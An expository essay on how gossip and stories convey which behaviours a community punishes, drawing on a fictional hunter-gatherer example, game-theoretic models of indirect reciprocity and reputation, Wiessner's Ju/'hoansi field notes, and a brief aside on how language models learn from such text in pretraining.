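# Gossip and Storytelling as Ways of Passing On Social Sanctions

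## How talk and stories can tell people what gets punished

People learn what their community will tolerate partly through gossip and stories. Someone who hears that a neighbour cheated a customer and lost his trade learns that cheating can be punished. Psychologists call this kind of learning from other people's experiences vicarious learning. Anthropologists, economists and biologists also study such talk, mostly to understand how people manage to cooperate, though they do not always use the same terms for the same things.

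Dores Cruz, Nieper and colleagues (2021), in *An integrative definition and framework to study gossip*, reviewed 324 articles that define gossip and found that they agree on two points. Gossip involves a sender, a receiver and a target, and the target is absent or unaware of what the other two are saying. On that definition gossip can be positive, neutral or negative, so praise for an absent colleague counts. Giardini and Wittek (2019), in *Silence Is Golden*, defined gossip more narrowly, as evaluative information that the sender would have withheld if the target had been present. The broad definition suits the study of norms better, since people can learn from praise as well as from blame.

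A social norm is a shared expectation, written or unwritten, about what members of a group should or should not do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* (2020) counts as norms both the ban on theft and the rule about how close to stand to someone while talking. According to the encyclopedia entry *Norms*, a sanction is a reward or penalty for keeping or breaking a norm, and it can be material, like a fine, or symbolic, like a show of disapproval. Direct punishment is a penalty that someone delivers to the offender, such as a face-to-face rebuke, a fine or a blow. A reputational sanction is a gain or loss that a person experiences because others have heard how they behaved. Sanction information is any statement or hint that an act met with approval or disapproval, or had social consequences for the person who did it.

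### A haunch under the roof

In an invented example, thirty hunter-gatherers live in a camp where hunters share large game. Tano kills an antelope and brings most of it to the fire, but hides a haunch in his hut. A week later, Besa is digging roots with Odi and says, "Tano kept a haunch back. We all found out, and nobody has asked him to hunt since." This is gossip because Tano is out of earshot, and it can affect Odi in several ways.

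He may avoid Tano. Researchers call this partner choice, and it is closely related to indirect reciprocity, in which people help those known for helping others. Either way, Tano suffers a reputational sanction even if nobody says anything to him.

If Odi is young, or has just married into the camp, he may also learn the rule. Besa never stated it, so he has to infer it from her tone and from the fact that she thought the matter worth mentioning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the newcomer's task as seeing that a norm governs some behaviour, then inferring what the norm is, whom it binds and when. Odi may not know whether the rule covers honey or only meat, or whether it binds a widow with small children. According to Molho and Wu (2021), in *Direct Punishment and Indirect Reputation-Based Tactics to Intervene Against Offenses*, gossip lets people test the limits of a convention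 safely. Odi can ask Besa whether keeping the liver would have been as bad, which is safer than keeping one to find out. Baumeister, Zhang and Vohs (2004), in *Gossip as Cultural Learning*, proposed more generally that gossip anecdotes teach people the rules of their culture.

Besa's remark contains both the offence and the penalty, but they are separate pieces of information. If she had said only "Tano kept a haunch back, the greedy man", Odi could have learned the rule but not what happens to people who break it. If she had said only "Nobody hunts with Tano any more", he would have learned the penalty but not the offence. People who live together can leave out either half and trust the listener to supply it. Even from the full remark, Odi learns of only one case. He can't tell how often offenders are punished, because he doesn't know how many other haunches have been hidden without anyone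 finding out.

Odi also learns something about everyone else from Besa's remark. Suppose he is willing to share his meat as long as the others share theirs. He then has a coordination problem, because knowing the rule himself does not settle what the others will do. He also needs what Smith and colleagues (2017), in *Cooperation and the evolution of hunter-gatherer storytelling*, call meta-knowledge, meaning knowledge that other people also know how to act. He gets some from Besa's remark, since she plainly knows the rule, and if the whole camp has stopped hunting with Tano, the camp presumably knows it too. But Odi has heard this from one person beside a root patch, and nobody else knows that he has heard it. If Besa made the same remark at the fire with all thirty present, it would provide much more meta-knowledge, because everyone would know that the others had heard it.

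Last, Odi may think that if Besa tells him about Tano, she will tell others about Odi, so he may bring his next antelope to the fire whole. Molho and Wu class this as general deterrence, the prevention of offences by anyone who might commit them, including people who never have. It can work even if Odi learned nothing about the rule, which he may have known since he was four. Besa's talk changed his estimate of how far news of a breach will travel.

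### What a stranger could take from the same words

Suppose an anthropologist wrote down Besa's remark and a reader in another country finds it sixty years later. The reader cannot refuse to hunt with Tano. She also has no reason to fear Besa's gossip, since nobody whose opinion matters to her will ever hear it. Avoiding an offender and fearing talk about oneself both depend on the listener living in the community.

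*Gossip as an effective and low-cost form of punishment* (Feinberg, Cheng and Willer, 2012) gives three reasons why gossip should be most effective as a punishment in small societies. Everyone knows everyone, so news can reach the whole group. Those who hear it are likely to have dealings with the target, and each of them is a larger share of the people the target has to live with. In a camp of thirty, for example, telling one person informs about a thirtieth of the community, a far larger share than in a city.

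The reader can still learn from the words that this camp expected hunters to share, and that a man who hid meat lost his hunting companions. She gets only part of the meta-knowledge, because she knows that everyone in the camp knew the rule but has nobody there to coordinate with.

The reader is at a disadvantage because she cannot fill in what Besa left out. Odi knows that a haunch is a lot of meat and that keeping it back is an offence. A reader who buys her meat in a shop might think "Tano kept a haunch back" is a remark about thrift. To learn from words alone, she needs speakers who spell things out, or many other conversations from which to work out what Besa took for granted.

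People who know a rule and the penalty for breaking it may still break it. Odi might tell a visitor that hiding meat is wrong, describe exactly how Tano was punished for it, and then hide a haunch the next evening because he thinks he has found a better hiding place. The visitor would need to ask Odi separate questions to learn whether he knew the rule and whether he knew the penalty, and would need to watch him come home from a hunt to learn whether he followed the rule.

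### Does gossip replace punishment, or is it punishment?

Economists study the meat problem in a simplified form called the public goods game. In a typical version, four players get 10 coins each and decide how many to pay into a common fund. The experimenter doubles the fund and divides it equally among all four, regardless of who paid, so a player gets back half a coin for each coin she pays in. Each player ends with 20 coins if everyone pays in everything, and with 10 if nobody pays. But if one player keeps her coins while the other three pay in all of theirs, she ends with 25 and they end with 15. With n players and a multiplier r, each coin paid in returns r/n to the payer, and the dilemma exists whenever r is greater than 1 and smaller than n.

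Experimenters then add features to the game to see whether cooperation holds up. Wu, Balliet and Van Lange (2016), in *Gossip Versus Punishment*, added options to punish and to gossip. With the punishment option, players could pay to have coins deducted from someone else, three for each coin paid. With the gossip option, they could send a note about a group member to the people that member would play with next.

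Everyone gains when somebody punishes a free-rider, but only the punisher has to sacrifice anything, so each person would rather leave it to someone else. Theorists call this the second-order free-rider problem. Guala (2012) argued in *Reciprocity* that people outside the laboratory mostly do not face the problem in this form. He accepted that the experiments measure a real willingness to punish at a personal loss, but denied that they show such punishment sustaining cooperation in ordinary life. He pointed to ethnographies of small societies in which people deal with most offences through ridicule, gossip, reproach and ostracism, which require little or no sacrifice from the people who use them.

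Guala's main example is a real case like that of Tano's haunch. The anthropologist Colin Turnbull lived with a band of Mbuti in central Congo, who hunted by driving animals into a long line of nets. One of them, Cephu, whom others already gossiped about, slipped his net in front of everybody else's and speared the first animal to run. On the walk home several hunters criticized him behind his back, and some of the youngsters jeered at him. At a meeting in camp another headman quietly invited him to leave if he thought himself too good for the rest. Cephu gave in. The others emptied his family's baskets and cooking pots, and took the liver that his wife had hidden under the leaves of her roof. Later someone brought him food. Guala concedes that this was material punishment, but the punishers lost little by it, since a whole band acted against one man who could not hit back, and they got to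 eat the food they took. It is also hard to tell where in the story talk about Cephu ended and his punishment began.

Feinberg and colleagues wrote their paper as a reply to Guala, and largely agreed with him. He described gossip as a low-cost sanction. They called it a form of punishment that reduces the need for more costly punishment and so eases the second-order problem. The 2016 experiment instead treats gossip and punishment as rival mechanisms, which is a natural way to compare them. Molho and Wu side with Feinberg's group. They define punishment as a response to an offence that imposes costs on the offender, whether or not it deters him, and they class gossip and ostracism as "indirect punishment". Junhui Wu is an author of both the 2016 paper and the one with Molho, which suggests that a fair part of the disagreement is about labels.

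Philosophers have been stricter about what counts as punishment. Linda Radzik, whose book on social punishment Messina reviews in *Everyday Punishment*, says punishment must be authorised, intentional, harmful, a reaction to a wrong and an expression of disapproval. Telling a friend over drinks that his partner has been flirting behind his back can meet all of these conditions. By that standard, Besa punishes Tano if she wants him to suffer for the haunch, but not if she only wants to spare Odi a bad hunting partner, though Tano loses a companion in both cases. Radzik also thinks that justified punishment must press the wrongdoer to make amends, which gossip cannot do because it never confronts him. This counts against gossip as a good way to punish, but leaves open whether it is a form of punishment.

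Part of the dispute is factual and concerns what gossipers risk and gain. If gossiping had no downside for them, there would be no second-order problem to solve, but Feinberg and colleagues do not go that far. They note that a gossiper risks retaliation and her own good name, but may also gain by looking well connected or public-spirited, and they regard it as unknown whether the gains outweigh the risks. Gossip also punishes only if its target minds it. Another reply to Guala, *Special human vulnerability to low-cost collective punishment* (2012), argues that punishment this easy on the punisher requires people to be unusually vulnerable to gossip.

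Who learns what gets punished depends more on whom the speaker addresses than on what the talk is called. A hunter who rebukes Tano to his face informs Tano. When Besa gossips about Tano to Odi, she informs Odi, and Tano may notice only that nobody calls for him in the mornings. Molho and Wu consider this the chief weakness of gossip as a way to reform an offender, who may suffer the consequences without ever finding out which of his acts gave offence, even though bystanders hear the explanation. That is a good reason to keep "direct punishment" and "reputational sanction" separate, however one classifies gossip.

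### When gossip turns into a story

Besa's remark is already a very short story, with a character, a deed and an outcome. If people in the camp still tell it when Tano's grandchildren are old, it will no longer help anyone choose hunting partners, and will convey only the rule and the penalty. The line between gossip and stories is therefore blurry, and scholars who study one regularly write about the other. *Stories in Action* (2023), a review of research on stories, describes gossip as the most common way reputational information spreads.

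Stories differ from gossip in several ways. Many are fiction, so no living person's reputation is at stake and the teller can speak in front of anybody. For that reason alone, most tales are not gossip under Giardini and Wittek's narrow definition. People also retell stories, sometimes for generations, while most gossip goes stale once its target dies or moves away. Finally, a storyteller usually has an audience. When thirty people hear together how a greedy hunter came to grief, each sees that the others are hearing it too, so a story can supply meta-knowledge that private gossip mostly cannot.

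Fiction can teach a rule without showing accurately how people enforce it. If a storyteller turns the greedy hunter to stone, children can learn that hiding meat is bad, and perhaps how bad, but they would learn more about what the neighbours would actually do from Besa's report, even though it is duller.

### Text with no camp around it

Much gossip and storytelling is now written down in forums, news reports and posts about other people's behaviour, and language models learn from it. A language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. In pretraining, the first stage of building one, developers run the program through a very large collection of text, much of it from web pages (a web corpus). At each point, the program gives a probability to every possible next piece of text, usually a word or part of a word. The error is usually measured as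 the negative logarithm of the probability given to the piece that actually came next, which is about 4.6 for a probability of 1 in 100 and about 0.7 for 1 in 2. The training procedure then adjusts the program's internal numbers to raise that probability, and developers repeat this over trillions of pieces.

A model in pretraining might learn both the rule and the penalty from words alone, as Besa's distant reader could, even though it has no hunting partners to choose among and nobody withholds meat from it. Training adjusts the model according to how accurately it predicts the text, regardless of whether the hunter in the text shared his antelope or hid it. But a model that has to continue "Tano hid the meat, and after that nobody would" will predict better if its internal numbers reflect what tends to happen to people who hide meat. Whether it learns this depends first on how much of a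 web corpus is talk of this kind, and how often the writers state the offence and its consequences instead of assuming readers already know them. A model that has learned what happened to Tano may or may not act differently as a result.

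## Mathematical models of gossip and cooperation

Tano may lose his hunting companions because of Besa's remark about the hidden haunch. Whether that risk keeps other hunters honest depends on how many people hear about offences, whether they agree about the offender, and whether the reports are true. Theorists have studied these questions using a game even simpler than the public goods game.

In the donation game, one player (the donor) can give another (the recipient) a benefit b at a smaller cost c to themselves. If the donor refuses, neither gets anything. The two players will almost certainly never meet again, so the recipient can't return the favour, and a donor who thinks only about this round should refuse. Helping can benefit the donor only if somebody else finds out and later treats the donor better for it, which is the simplest form of indirect reciprocity. The game is so simple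 that researchers have had language models play it.

Nowak and Sigmund (1998), in *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring / The Dynamics of Indirect Reciprocity*, gave every player an image score, which rises by one point when the player helps and falls by one when he refuses. Donors look at the recipient's score before deciding whether to help. In one simulated population of 100, where players left offspring in proportion to their earnings, after 166 generations every player followed the same strategy of helping anyone whose score was zero or higher. When Nowak and Sigmund let offspring occasionally mutate, cooperation rose and fell in endless cycles. Once the cheats had died out, players who checked scores did no better than players who helped everybody. The indiscriminate helpers could therefore spread by chance, and cheats could then exploit them.

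### How many people need to hear

Nowak and Sigmund also solved a simplified version analytically. Only a player's last act as a donor counts, and there is a probability q that a donor knows what the recipient did. If he doesn't know, he gives the recipient the benefit of the doubt and helps.

Suppose everyone plays this way and one player considers refusing. In each round she is equally likely to be a donor or a recipient, so on average she will be a recipient once before she next gets the chance to clear her name. On that occasion the donor knows about her refusal with probability q, and if he knows, she goes without b. Refusing therefore saves her c and loses her qb on average. Helping pays better if qb is greater than c, or in other words if

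q > c/b.

The condition has the same form as Hamilton's rule in biology, under which animals evolve to help a relative if their degree of relatedness exceeds c/b.

If carrying a load of firewood for a neighbour costs the helper 1 and is worth 3 to the neighbour, then q, the chance of knowing how someone has behaved, has to exceed 1/3. Odi did not see whether Tano helped the last person who asked him, but he can ask acquaintances, each of whom has an independent 10% chance of having seen it. If he asks three, the chance that at least one saw it is 1 − 0.9³, or about 0.27, which is too low. If he asks four, it is about 0.34, which is just enough. But if the four always sit at the same fire, they will have seen the same things, and asking the fourth adds nothing.

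Even then, helping benefits the helper only if people expect to live together for a long time. The average number of rounds has to exceed (bq + c)/(bq − c), which is about 64 with four acquaintances. Near the threshold, a little more gossip greatly lowers this minimum. A fifth acquaintance raises q to 0.41 and lowers the minimum to about 10.

In another simulation, about ten onlookers saw each interaction regardless of group size, so players in larger groups saw a smaller share of the interactions. Strategies that would help a person with no record made up 90% of those in play in groups of 20, 47% in groups of 50 and 18% in groups of 100. Nowak and Sigmund suggested that language eased this problem for humans by letting them learn from others about acts they did not see, but they did not model this communication.

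### When refusing a cheat looks like cheating

People who know what someone did must still decide how to judge him. Suppose Odi hears that Tano never carries wood for anyone, and so refuses to carry wood for Tano. Under image scoring, Odi's own score falls just as it would if he had refused a good neighbour. Nowak and Sigmund recognised this and treated the loss as a sacrifice players make to punish cheats. But the loss gives Odi a reason to help Tano, and if he refuses, others may refuse him. According to *Social norms and group-bounded indirect reciprocity*, later theorists showed that image scoring cannot keep cooperation stable once players make mistakes, such as failing to give help they meant to give.

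The usual remedy is a rule that also depends on the recipient's reputation. The table shows how an observer judges a donor under image scoring and three more complex rules that theorists often study.

| Rule | Donor helps a good person | Donor refuses a good person | Donor helps a bad person | Donor refuses a bad person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image scoring | good | bad | good | bad |
| Simple Standing | good | bad | good | good |
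| Stern Judging | good | bad | bad | good |
| Shunning | good | bad | bad | bad |

Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa systematically searched rules of this kind and found eight, which theorists call the leading eight, that keep cooperation stable despite errors. Takács, Gross and colleagues (2021) explain in *Networks of reliable reputations and cooperation* that under all eight, a player in good standing can refuse to help a bad player without losing her good reputation, and a bad player can regain a good reputation by helping a good one.

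Gossip that reports only the act does not give listeners enough information to apply these rules. "Odi wouldn't carry Tano's wood" is evidence that Odi is mean or just, depending on what the listener already thinks of Tano. Besa has to mention Tano's record or trust her listener to know it, which somebody reading her words sixty years later would not.

### Private opinions drift apart

The leading eight work well when everybody agrees on each player's reputation. The early models assumed this agreement, as though current reputations were posted on a public board, but people in a camp have no such board.

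Suppose everyone follows Stern Judging, but Odi was away when the news about Tano went round. Odi thinks Tano is a decent man and carries his wood. Besa, who regards Tano as a cheat, sees this, thinks badly of Odi and refuses to help him. A cousin who thinks well of Odi sees her refusal and thinks badly of Besa. Because Odi missed one piece of news, two more reputations have been damaged, although all three people applied the rule correctly.

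In *Indirect reciprocity with private, noisy, and incomplete information*, Hilbe, Schmid and colleagues (2018) simulated populations whose members keep private records, miss some interactions and misread others. Most of the "leading eight" strategies became unstable, and only three sustained any cooperation, though much less than when reputations were public.

*The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity* modelled players who sometimes forgave others by giving them a good reputation when the rule called for a bad one. This did not resolve disagreements about reputations, because players did not all forgive the same people and so created new disagreements. Schmid, Ekbatani and colleagues (2023), in *Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information*, had more success with players who kept a running score for each person,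 so that one misreading seldom changed how they treated that person. Four of the eight rules then supported high rates of cooperation.

Another possible solution is to let players talk to each other, which they never did in the 2018 simulations. A news release about that work, *Scientists develop new and more realistic model of human interaction* (2018), mentioned early numerical evidence that communication reduces errors and increases cooperation.

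### How gossip restores agreement

In *A mechanistic model of gossip, reputations, and cooperation*, Kawakatsu, Kessinger and Plotkin (2023) worked out how much gossip a population needs to sustain cooperation. Their population contains players who always help, players who never help, and discriminators, who help only people they think well of. Everybody plays the donation game with everybody else, once as donor and once as recipient. Each player then forms a private opinion of every donor by watching one of that donor's acts, picked at random, and occasionally misjudges it.

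Next the players gossip. In each round, every player picks a random peer for each person in the group and adopts that peer's opinion of the person. After a set number of rounds they go back to watching, and they alternate between watching and gossiping until reputations settle. Players compare earnings and begin to imitate the more successful strategies only after that.

Copying leads to agreement because two players' opinions of Tano can come from the same peer. If we trace both opinions back round by round from the end of the gossip, in a group of N players, there is a 1/N chance at each step that they lead to the same peer, in which case the two players now agree. The chance that this never happens in T rounds is (1 − 1/N)^T, or roughly e^(−T/N), and gossip reduces disagreement in the group to that fraction of its initial level. Kawakatsu and colleagues write τ for T/N.

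Gossip of this kind makes opinions more uniform without making them more accurate. If 60% of people in each of a hundred camps thought well of Tano, and each camp gossiped for long enough, about sixty camps would end up unanimously for him and about forty unanimously against. Cooperation still benefits from this agreement, because under Stern Judging a discriminator's refusal looks unjust only to someone who disagrees with her about the person she refused.

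Without gossip, a population of discriminators who follow Stern Judging might as well toss coins. A player thinks well of another with probability one half, two players agree about a third half the time, and players who never help take over however valuable help is. With gossip, discriminators can resist them under two conditions. Write B for the ratio b/c, α for the chance of misjudging an act, and ε for the chance that a donor who means to help fails to. First, B has to exceed

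B* = 1 / [(1 − 2α)(1 − ε)],

which would be necessary even if all reputations were public. Second, τ has to exceed

τ* = ln{ [2 − B / (B − 1/(2(1 − α)))] × [B / (B − B*)] }.

For the firewood example, with both error rates at 2%, B* is about 1.06 and τ* is about 0.21. A group of 100 then needs 21 rounds of gossip between bouts of watching. If the firewood is worth only 2, the group needs 34 rounds. Twenty-one rounds remove only about a fifth of the disagreements, but the effect builds up because players judge the next acts with the opinions they now share.

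The number of rounds grows in proportion to the size of the group, and errors of either kind increase it. Kawakatsu and colleagues also tried a version in which players consult a single randomly chosen gossip instead of many peers. This version is mathematically equivalent, and a chance of a little over 40% of consulting the gossip has the same effect as the 21 rounds.

People also misunderstand what they hear. When players in the model sometimes mistook a peer's opinion for its opposite, the group needed more gossip to sustain cooperation, and even with unlimited gossip, cooperation required a higher benefit-to-cost ratio.

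Cooperation needs less gossip if garbling mostly turns bad reputations into good ones. Under Stern Judging, a strong bias in the other direction can also help if garbling is common enough, because slander leads people to agree that someone is bad, and refusing to cooperate with that person then earns a good reputation. Under Simple Standing and Shunning, slander only makes cooperation harder. The Stern Judging result may not apply to real slander, which usually has a target, whereas players in the model slander everyone alike. Kawakatsu and colleagues leave open what happens when people speak well of their own group and ill of another.

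This gossip also carries much less information than Besa's remark. Players pass on only a verdict, good or bad, without saying what the person did, while real gossip, as *Dynamical Models Explaining Social Balance and Evolution of Cooperation* points out, is often about what somebody did. From the start, every player also knows the rule for judging others. A newcomer who knew no norms could not learn one from these verdicts alone. The model explains how gossip can help enforce a norm that people already share, but not how they came to share it.

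### Why anyone would bother to gossip

Kawakatsu and colleagues fix the amount of gossip in advance. But gossiping takes time and gives away information that may be valuable, so it isn't obvious why anyone would do it. *Psst — Wanna Know Why Gossip Has Evolved in Every Human Society?* (Gilson, 2024) describes a model by Xinyue Pan, Vincent Hsiao, Dana Nau and Michele Gelfand in which gossiping itself can spread or die out. Simulated agents interact and gossip with their neighbours, and tend to copy strategies that earn more.

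Across all the simulations, 90% of agents became gossipers. Their gossip helped listeners find cooperative partners, and the gossipers gained because other agents behaved less selfishly around them. Feinberg and colleagues had left open whether a gossiper's gains outweigh her risks, and in these simulations gossipers benefited on balance.

Cooperation rates were high as long as the gossip was accurate, even though nearly 60% of the agents ended up with a strategy that the researchers classed as exploitive and another 18% with an opportunistic one. Opportunists cooperate only with agents they know to be gossipers. Gelfand argues that opportunists and gossipers need each other, since gossipers give opportunists a reason to behave and opportunists give gossipers their power to deter selfishness. A human opportunist of this sort would know the rule and the penalty but would follow the rule only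 around people known to gossip.

The 90% figure comes from a simulation and could change with the strategies available to agents or the way they meet. Gelfand herself says the finding would be very difficult to prove in a large, long-term experiment. A model can show that a mechanism would work if people behaved in a certain way, but finding out whether they do takes evidence about people. Different mechanisms may also produce the same result. In Kawakatsu and colleagues' model, everybody has to deal with everybody else, and gossip works by settling disagreements. Tano's companions stopped hunting with him, which is partner choice, and other theorists have shown that this can support cooperation too. If an anthropologist found a camp where people gossiped and shared meat, either mechanism could explain it.

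### When it pays to lie

Garbling is an accident, and modellers usually give it a fixed rate. Lying is a strategy, so if it pays it can spread, even from a few liars. Wu, Számadó and colleagues (2021), in *Honesty and dishonesty in gossip strategies*, worked out when it pays. Their gossiper takes no part in the game herself, but has a stake in how the receiver and the target fare, for instance because they are her relatives or her rivals. Her own outcome is

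E_g = V_r E_r + V_t E_t,

where E_r and E_t are the payoffs of the receiver and the target, and V_r and V_t are her stakes in them, which can be negative. She does best to be honest when honesty gives her a higher total than lying.

Suppose Besa knows that Tano never helps anyone, and Odi is deciding whether to carry Tano's wood. If she warns Odi, he is better off by 1 and Tano is worse off by 3. The warning benefits her only if her stake in Odi, V_r, is more than three times her stake in Tano, V_t. If she has the same positive stake in both men, she does better by covering for Tano, because he gains more from the help than Odi loses by giving it. If Odi is her friend and Tano her rival, an honest warning always benefits her, but so would slandering Tano if he were generous. This is a problem for anyone relying on gossip, because the people who know most about an offender are often his friends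 and family, who have the least reason to report him.

The model makes lying easy by assuming that listeners believe whatever they hear and that a liar's own reputation never suffers. Wu and colleagues add that many societies have strong norms of honesty, which might override calculations about whether to lie.

Real listeners can also ignore gossip. *A unified framework of direct and indirect reciprocity* (Schmid, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2021) describes earlier simulations in which players could misrepresent each other's reputations and tended to ignore outside information once it became unreliable. Ignoring gossip keeps lies from working, but it also makes honest gossip useless. Laboratory experiments have produced mixed results on how inaccurate gossip can be and still be useful.

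*Evaluating mechanisms that could support credible reputations and cooperation* considers two gentler remedies, social bonding and cross-checking. A bond between gossiper and listener would give the gossiper a greater stake in the listener, making an honest warning more worthwhile. On cross-checking, Takács and colleagues cite evidence that people trust gossip more when it comes from several independent sources, and that they take into account the gossiper's relationship with the target.

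However, cross-checking makes news harder to get. When one report was enough to convince Odi, he needed four acquaintances, each with a 10% chance of having seen the act, to bring q above 1/3. If he requires two independent witnesses, four acquaintances give a q of only about 5%, and he needs twelve to bring it back above 1/3.

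## What field notes, recorders and diaries show about everyday gossip

Players in the models see what somebody did or hear about it from others, but they never scold an offender in public. Real people do, so a newcomer can learn what gets punished by overhearing a quarrel as well as by listening to gossip. The anthropologist Polly Wiessner counted both kinds of talk in 308 conversations among the Ju/'hoansi, who live in the Kalahari in Botswana and Namibia (*Norm Enforcement among the Ju/'hoansi Bushmen*, 2005).

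### Criticism in a Ju/'hoansi camp

Wiessner's field notes cover 152 conversations from 1974 and 156 from 1996 and 1997. The first set came from four camps in Botswana, where people got at least 90% of their living from hunting and gathering. The second came from two Namibian villages, whose residents by then relied mostly on government rations, wages, pensions and selling crafts. She set aside blocks of three or four hours and, when more than three people were present, took notes on everything they talked about, however trivial. She left out blocks when people were drunk. If anyone praised or criticised somebody, she noted who started it, who joined in and what happened over the following days, weeks or months.

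Wiessner had collected the notes for other purposes, so the sample isn't random, and one offence could lead to several conversations. She therefore treats her percentages as descriptions of what she heard and relies little on statistical tests.

People criticised somebody in 171 of the conversations (56%) and praised somebody in only 22 (7%). Most of the others were stories or news that contained no judgement of anyone. When people did praise someone, it was usually for hunting, music, healing or skill in exchanging gifts, and only once for generosity. Wiessner thinks this is because the Ju/'hoansi regard sharing as routine. Thanking a man for meat would imply that he had done the others a favour and they now owed him something, which threatens the equality they insist on. A child in one of these camps could see people sharing every day but would rarely hear anyone express approval of it.

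The table shows what people criticised. The numbers add up to 235 because one conversation could concern several offences.

| What people criticised | Times raised | Share raised by groups of three or more |
|---|---|---|
| Neglecting relatives | 43 | 28% |
| Repeated stinginess, greed or laziness | 32 | 84% |
| Acting like a big shot | 29 | 100% |
| Making trouble, including malicious gossip | 27 | 78% |
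| Keeping apart from the rest | 26 | 100% |
| Land and politics | 22 | 95% |
| Drunkenness | 21 | 100% |
| Sexual misconduct | 20 | 85% |
| Possessions, out of jealousy | 15 | 53% |

When someone neglected a relative, other people mostly left it to that relative to complain. They told Wiessner that they "do not know their hearts", meaning they could not tell why somebody had failed to give food or help. But groups did complain on behalf of old or disabled people who were too weak to make themselves heard.

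Tano's offence, hiding meat, belongs in the second row. Only 5 of the 32 cases there concerned laziness, although every camp had capable people who produced far less than others. The Ju/'hoansi seldom bothered to scold the habitually lazy or stingy, but they thought less of them, and such people had fewer chances to marry and fewer exchange partners. The 308 conversations may understate how much laziness was punished, because, as Wiessner warns, conversations do not reveal when someone quietly stops helping another person. Besa told Odi that nobody hunted with Tano any more, but people can impose such a penalty for years without mentioning it.

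### Most offenders could hear

In 69% of the 171 cases, the offender was present or within earshot. In another 21%, close relatives of the offender were there, and the criticism would clearly get back to him. In the remaining 10%, he was absent and no relative was there to carry the message. In the evenings, one person's loud complaint could reach every hearth in the camp.

At most 31% of these cases were gossip, if gossip means talk about someone who is absent or unaware, and in two-thirds of those the speakers expected the offender to find out. The rest were direct verbal punishment. The audience averaged about seven adults when a group did the criticising, and children were always present. A child who overheard could learn the offence from the complaint and watch people impose the penalty. Public criticism can also supply the meta-knowledge that Besa's private remark mostly could not.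 Wiessner did not test what the children learned.

Her sampling probably makes gossip look rarer than it was, because she recorded talk only when more than three people were present. She would have missed Besa and Odi talking as they dug roots. She did learn of some private talk. Women started all eight complaints about meat sharing while the men kept quiet, but the men suggested in private that the offender would get nothing from their next kill. Her notes show that the Ju/'hoansi often criticised people publicly, but not how much they said about the same people in twos and threes.

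In the 10% of cases in which the offender was absent, people used the conversation to win support for punishing the offender later. Gossip in these cases was the first stage of direct punishment, which also complicates the idea that gossip replaces punishment.

### What happened to the offenders

The most common outcome, in 39% of cases, was that the target heard the message and did nothing visible. Wiessner estimates that about a third of these complaints later changed somebody's behaviour. In 1974 a respected leader at the settlement of /Kae/kae, one of the few there who owned cattle, sat in silence while others accused him of acting like a big shot and failing to share meat. Later he said that one of his cows was behaving dangerously, slaughtered it and gave everyone a share, so anyone who had missed the criticism would have thought the cow's behaviour was his reason.

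Targets responded more often to groups than to individuals. They showed no reaction in 63% of cases when one person complained, compared with 30% when a group did. In 26% of all cases the main result was that opinion turned against the offender, and in 13% he put things right or considered doing so. Harsher consequences were much rarer. People refused to share or deal with the offender in five cases, somebody left for a time in seven, a fight broke out in five, and the community drove someone out in two. Wiessner adds that offenders often broke the same norm again over the years, even though they had heard the rule and suffered the penalty.

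Some gossip covered both an offence and its penalty. In 1974 people were still discussing one of the best hunters in the area, who had moved to the hills with his family the year before because others believed he had committed incest. His daughter had died suddenly from a lump on her back, which they took as further proof. A newcomer could have learned from this what the offence was, what it led to and what the community accepted as evidence. By 1996 the man was living at /Kae/kae again and people respected him, so someone who had heard only the first half of the story would have wrongly thought the penalty was permanent.

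Wiessner's notes also bear on the second-order free-rider problem, in which everyone would rather leave punishment to somebody else. Group criticism involved everyone present in only 43 of 128 cases. Nobody punished those who held back, either in these conversations or in all her years with the Ju/'hoansi. Holding back could be useful, because it left the offender with enough friends to stay in the camp. The critics suffered in 11 of the 124 cases where Wiessner could judge this, usually through strained relations or a break in sharing. That supports Guala's view that punishing people in small societies does little harm to the punishers, though Wiessner argues that this is because people have worked out ways to limit the harm. Men, for instance, let women raise matters over which two men might fight.

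### Does gossip serve the group or the gossiper?

Anthropologists were arguing about why people talk about each other so much long before Wiessner analysed her notes. In *Gossip and Scandal*, Gluckman (1963) wrote that both maintain "the unity, morals and values of social groups". Someone who criticises another person has to say which standard that person failed to meet, and so repeats the standard.

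Gluckman's main example was Elizabeth Colson's study of the Makah, a Native American people on the coast of Washington State who numbered about 400 in 1942. Nearly everyone told her that their own family was high-class and the others were low-class. If a man gave feasts, his rivals called him newly rich and said he was covering up low birth. If he gave none, they called him stingy. Colson concluded that the backbiting kept Makah values alive, since by then the Makah had no other way to express them. A listener would have learned that birth and generosity mattered, but not how to avoid criticism.

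His other example was a Welsh village studied by Ronald Frankenberg, where most of the men worked in a town some miles away. The villagers started a brass band, then a choir, then a football club and then a carnival, and quarrels wrecked one after another. They quarrelled mainly behind each other's backs, which in Gluckman's view let them stay outwardly friendly and remain a community. Only insiders could criticise other villagers, and when Frankenberg joined in some criticism of a woman's card-playing, his landlady reminded him that he was talking about her prospective son-in-law's grandmother. This is good evidence that gossip marks who belongs, but weaker evidence that it holds a group together, because Gluckman counts both the villagers' friendliness and their feuds in favour of his theory, and it's hard to see what he would have counted against it.

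Robert Paine disagreed in 1967, describing most gossip as "information management". In *What is Hopi Gossip About?* (1970), Cox takes this to mean that people pass on or withhold information about others according to their own interests. On this view, Besa's remark about Tano might have more to do with a quarrel between their families than with the haunch.

Wiessner's data can be used to test parts of this dispute, though she did not collect them for that purpose. People criticized close and distant relatives at roughly the rates one would expect from the relatives' numbers in the village. If they had mainly used criticism against rivals, they should have criticized relatives less. People also rejected some self-serving accusations. In the 15 cases that the Ju/'hoansi put down to pure jealousy over possessions, others eventually told the complainer to be quiet. Wu and colleagues left this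 safeguard out of their model of dishonest gossip, in which listeners believe whatever they hear.

Other findings support Paine. Parents, children and siblings of the person who started the criticism made up 19% of those who joined in, but only 10% of the village. In 17 of the 124 cases, two groups were fighting over land that both had rights to. Wiessner also describes a campaign to depose an ageing village leader. Much of the criticism concerned how much tea and sugar he secretly consumed, but she considers the campaign essentially a power struggle. Each time his reputation was about to reach a new low, he recovered his influence by killing a large animal and sharing it out, or by performing brilliantly for tourists.

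The leader's rivals had selfish motives, but they needed a complaint that others would accept, and secret eating was one. Gluckman and Paine could therefore both be right about the same conversation. Whatever the speakers wanted, a child listening would have learned that hiding food is wrong, but might have got a false idea of who hid the most food, or of how much tea drinking people would tolerate before trying to remove a leader.

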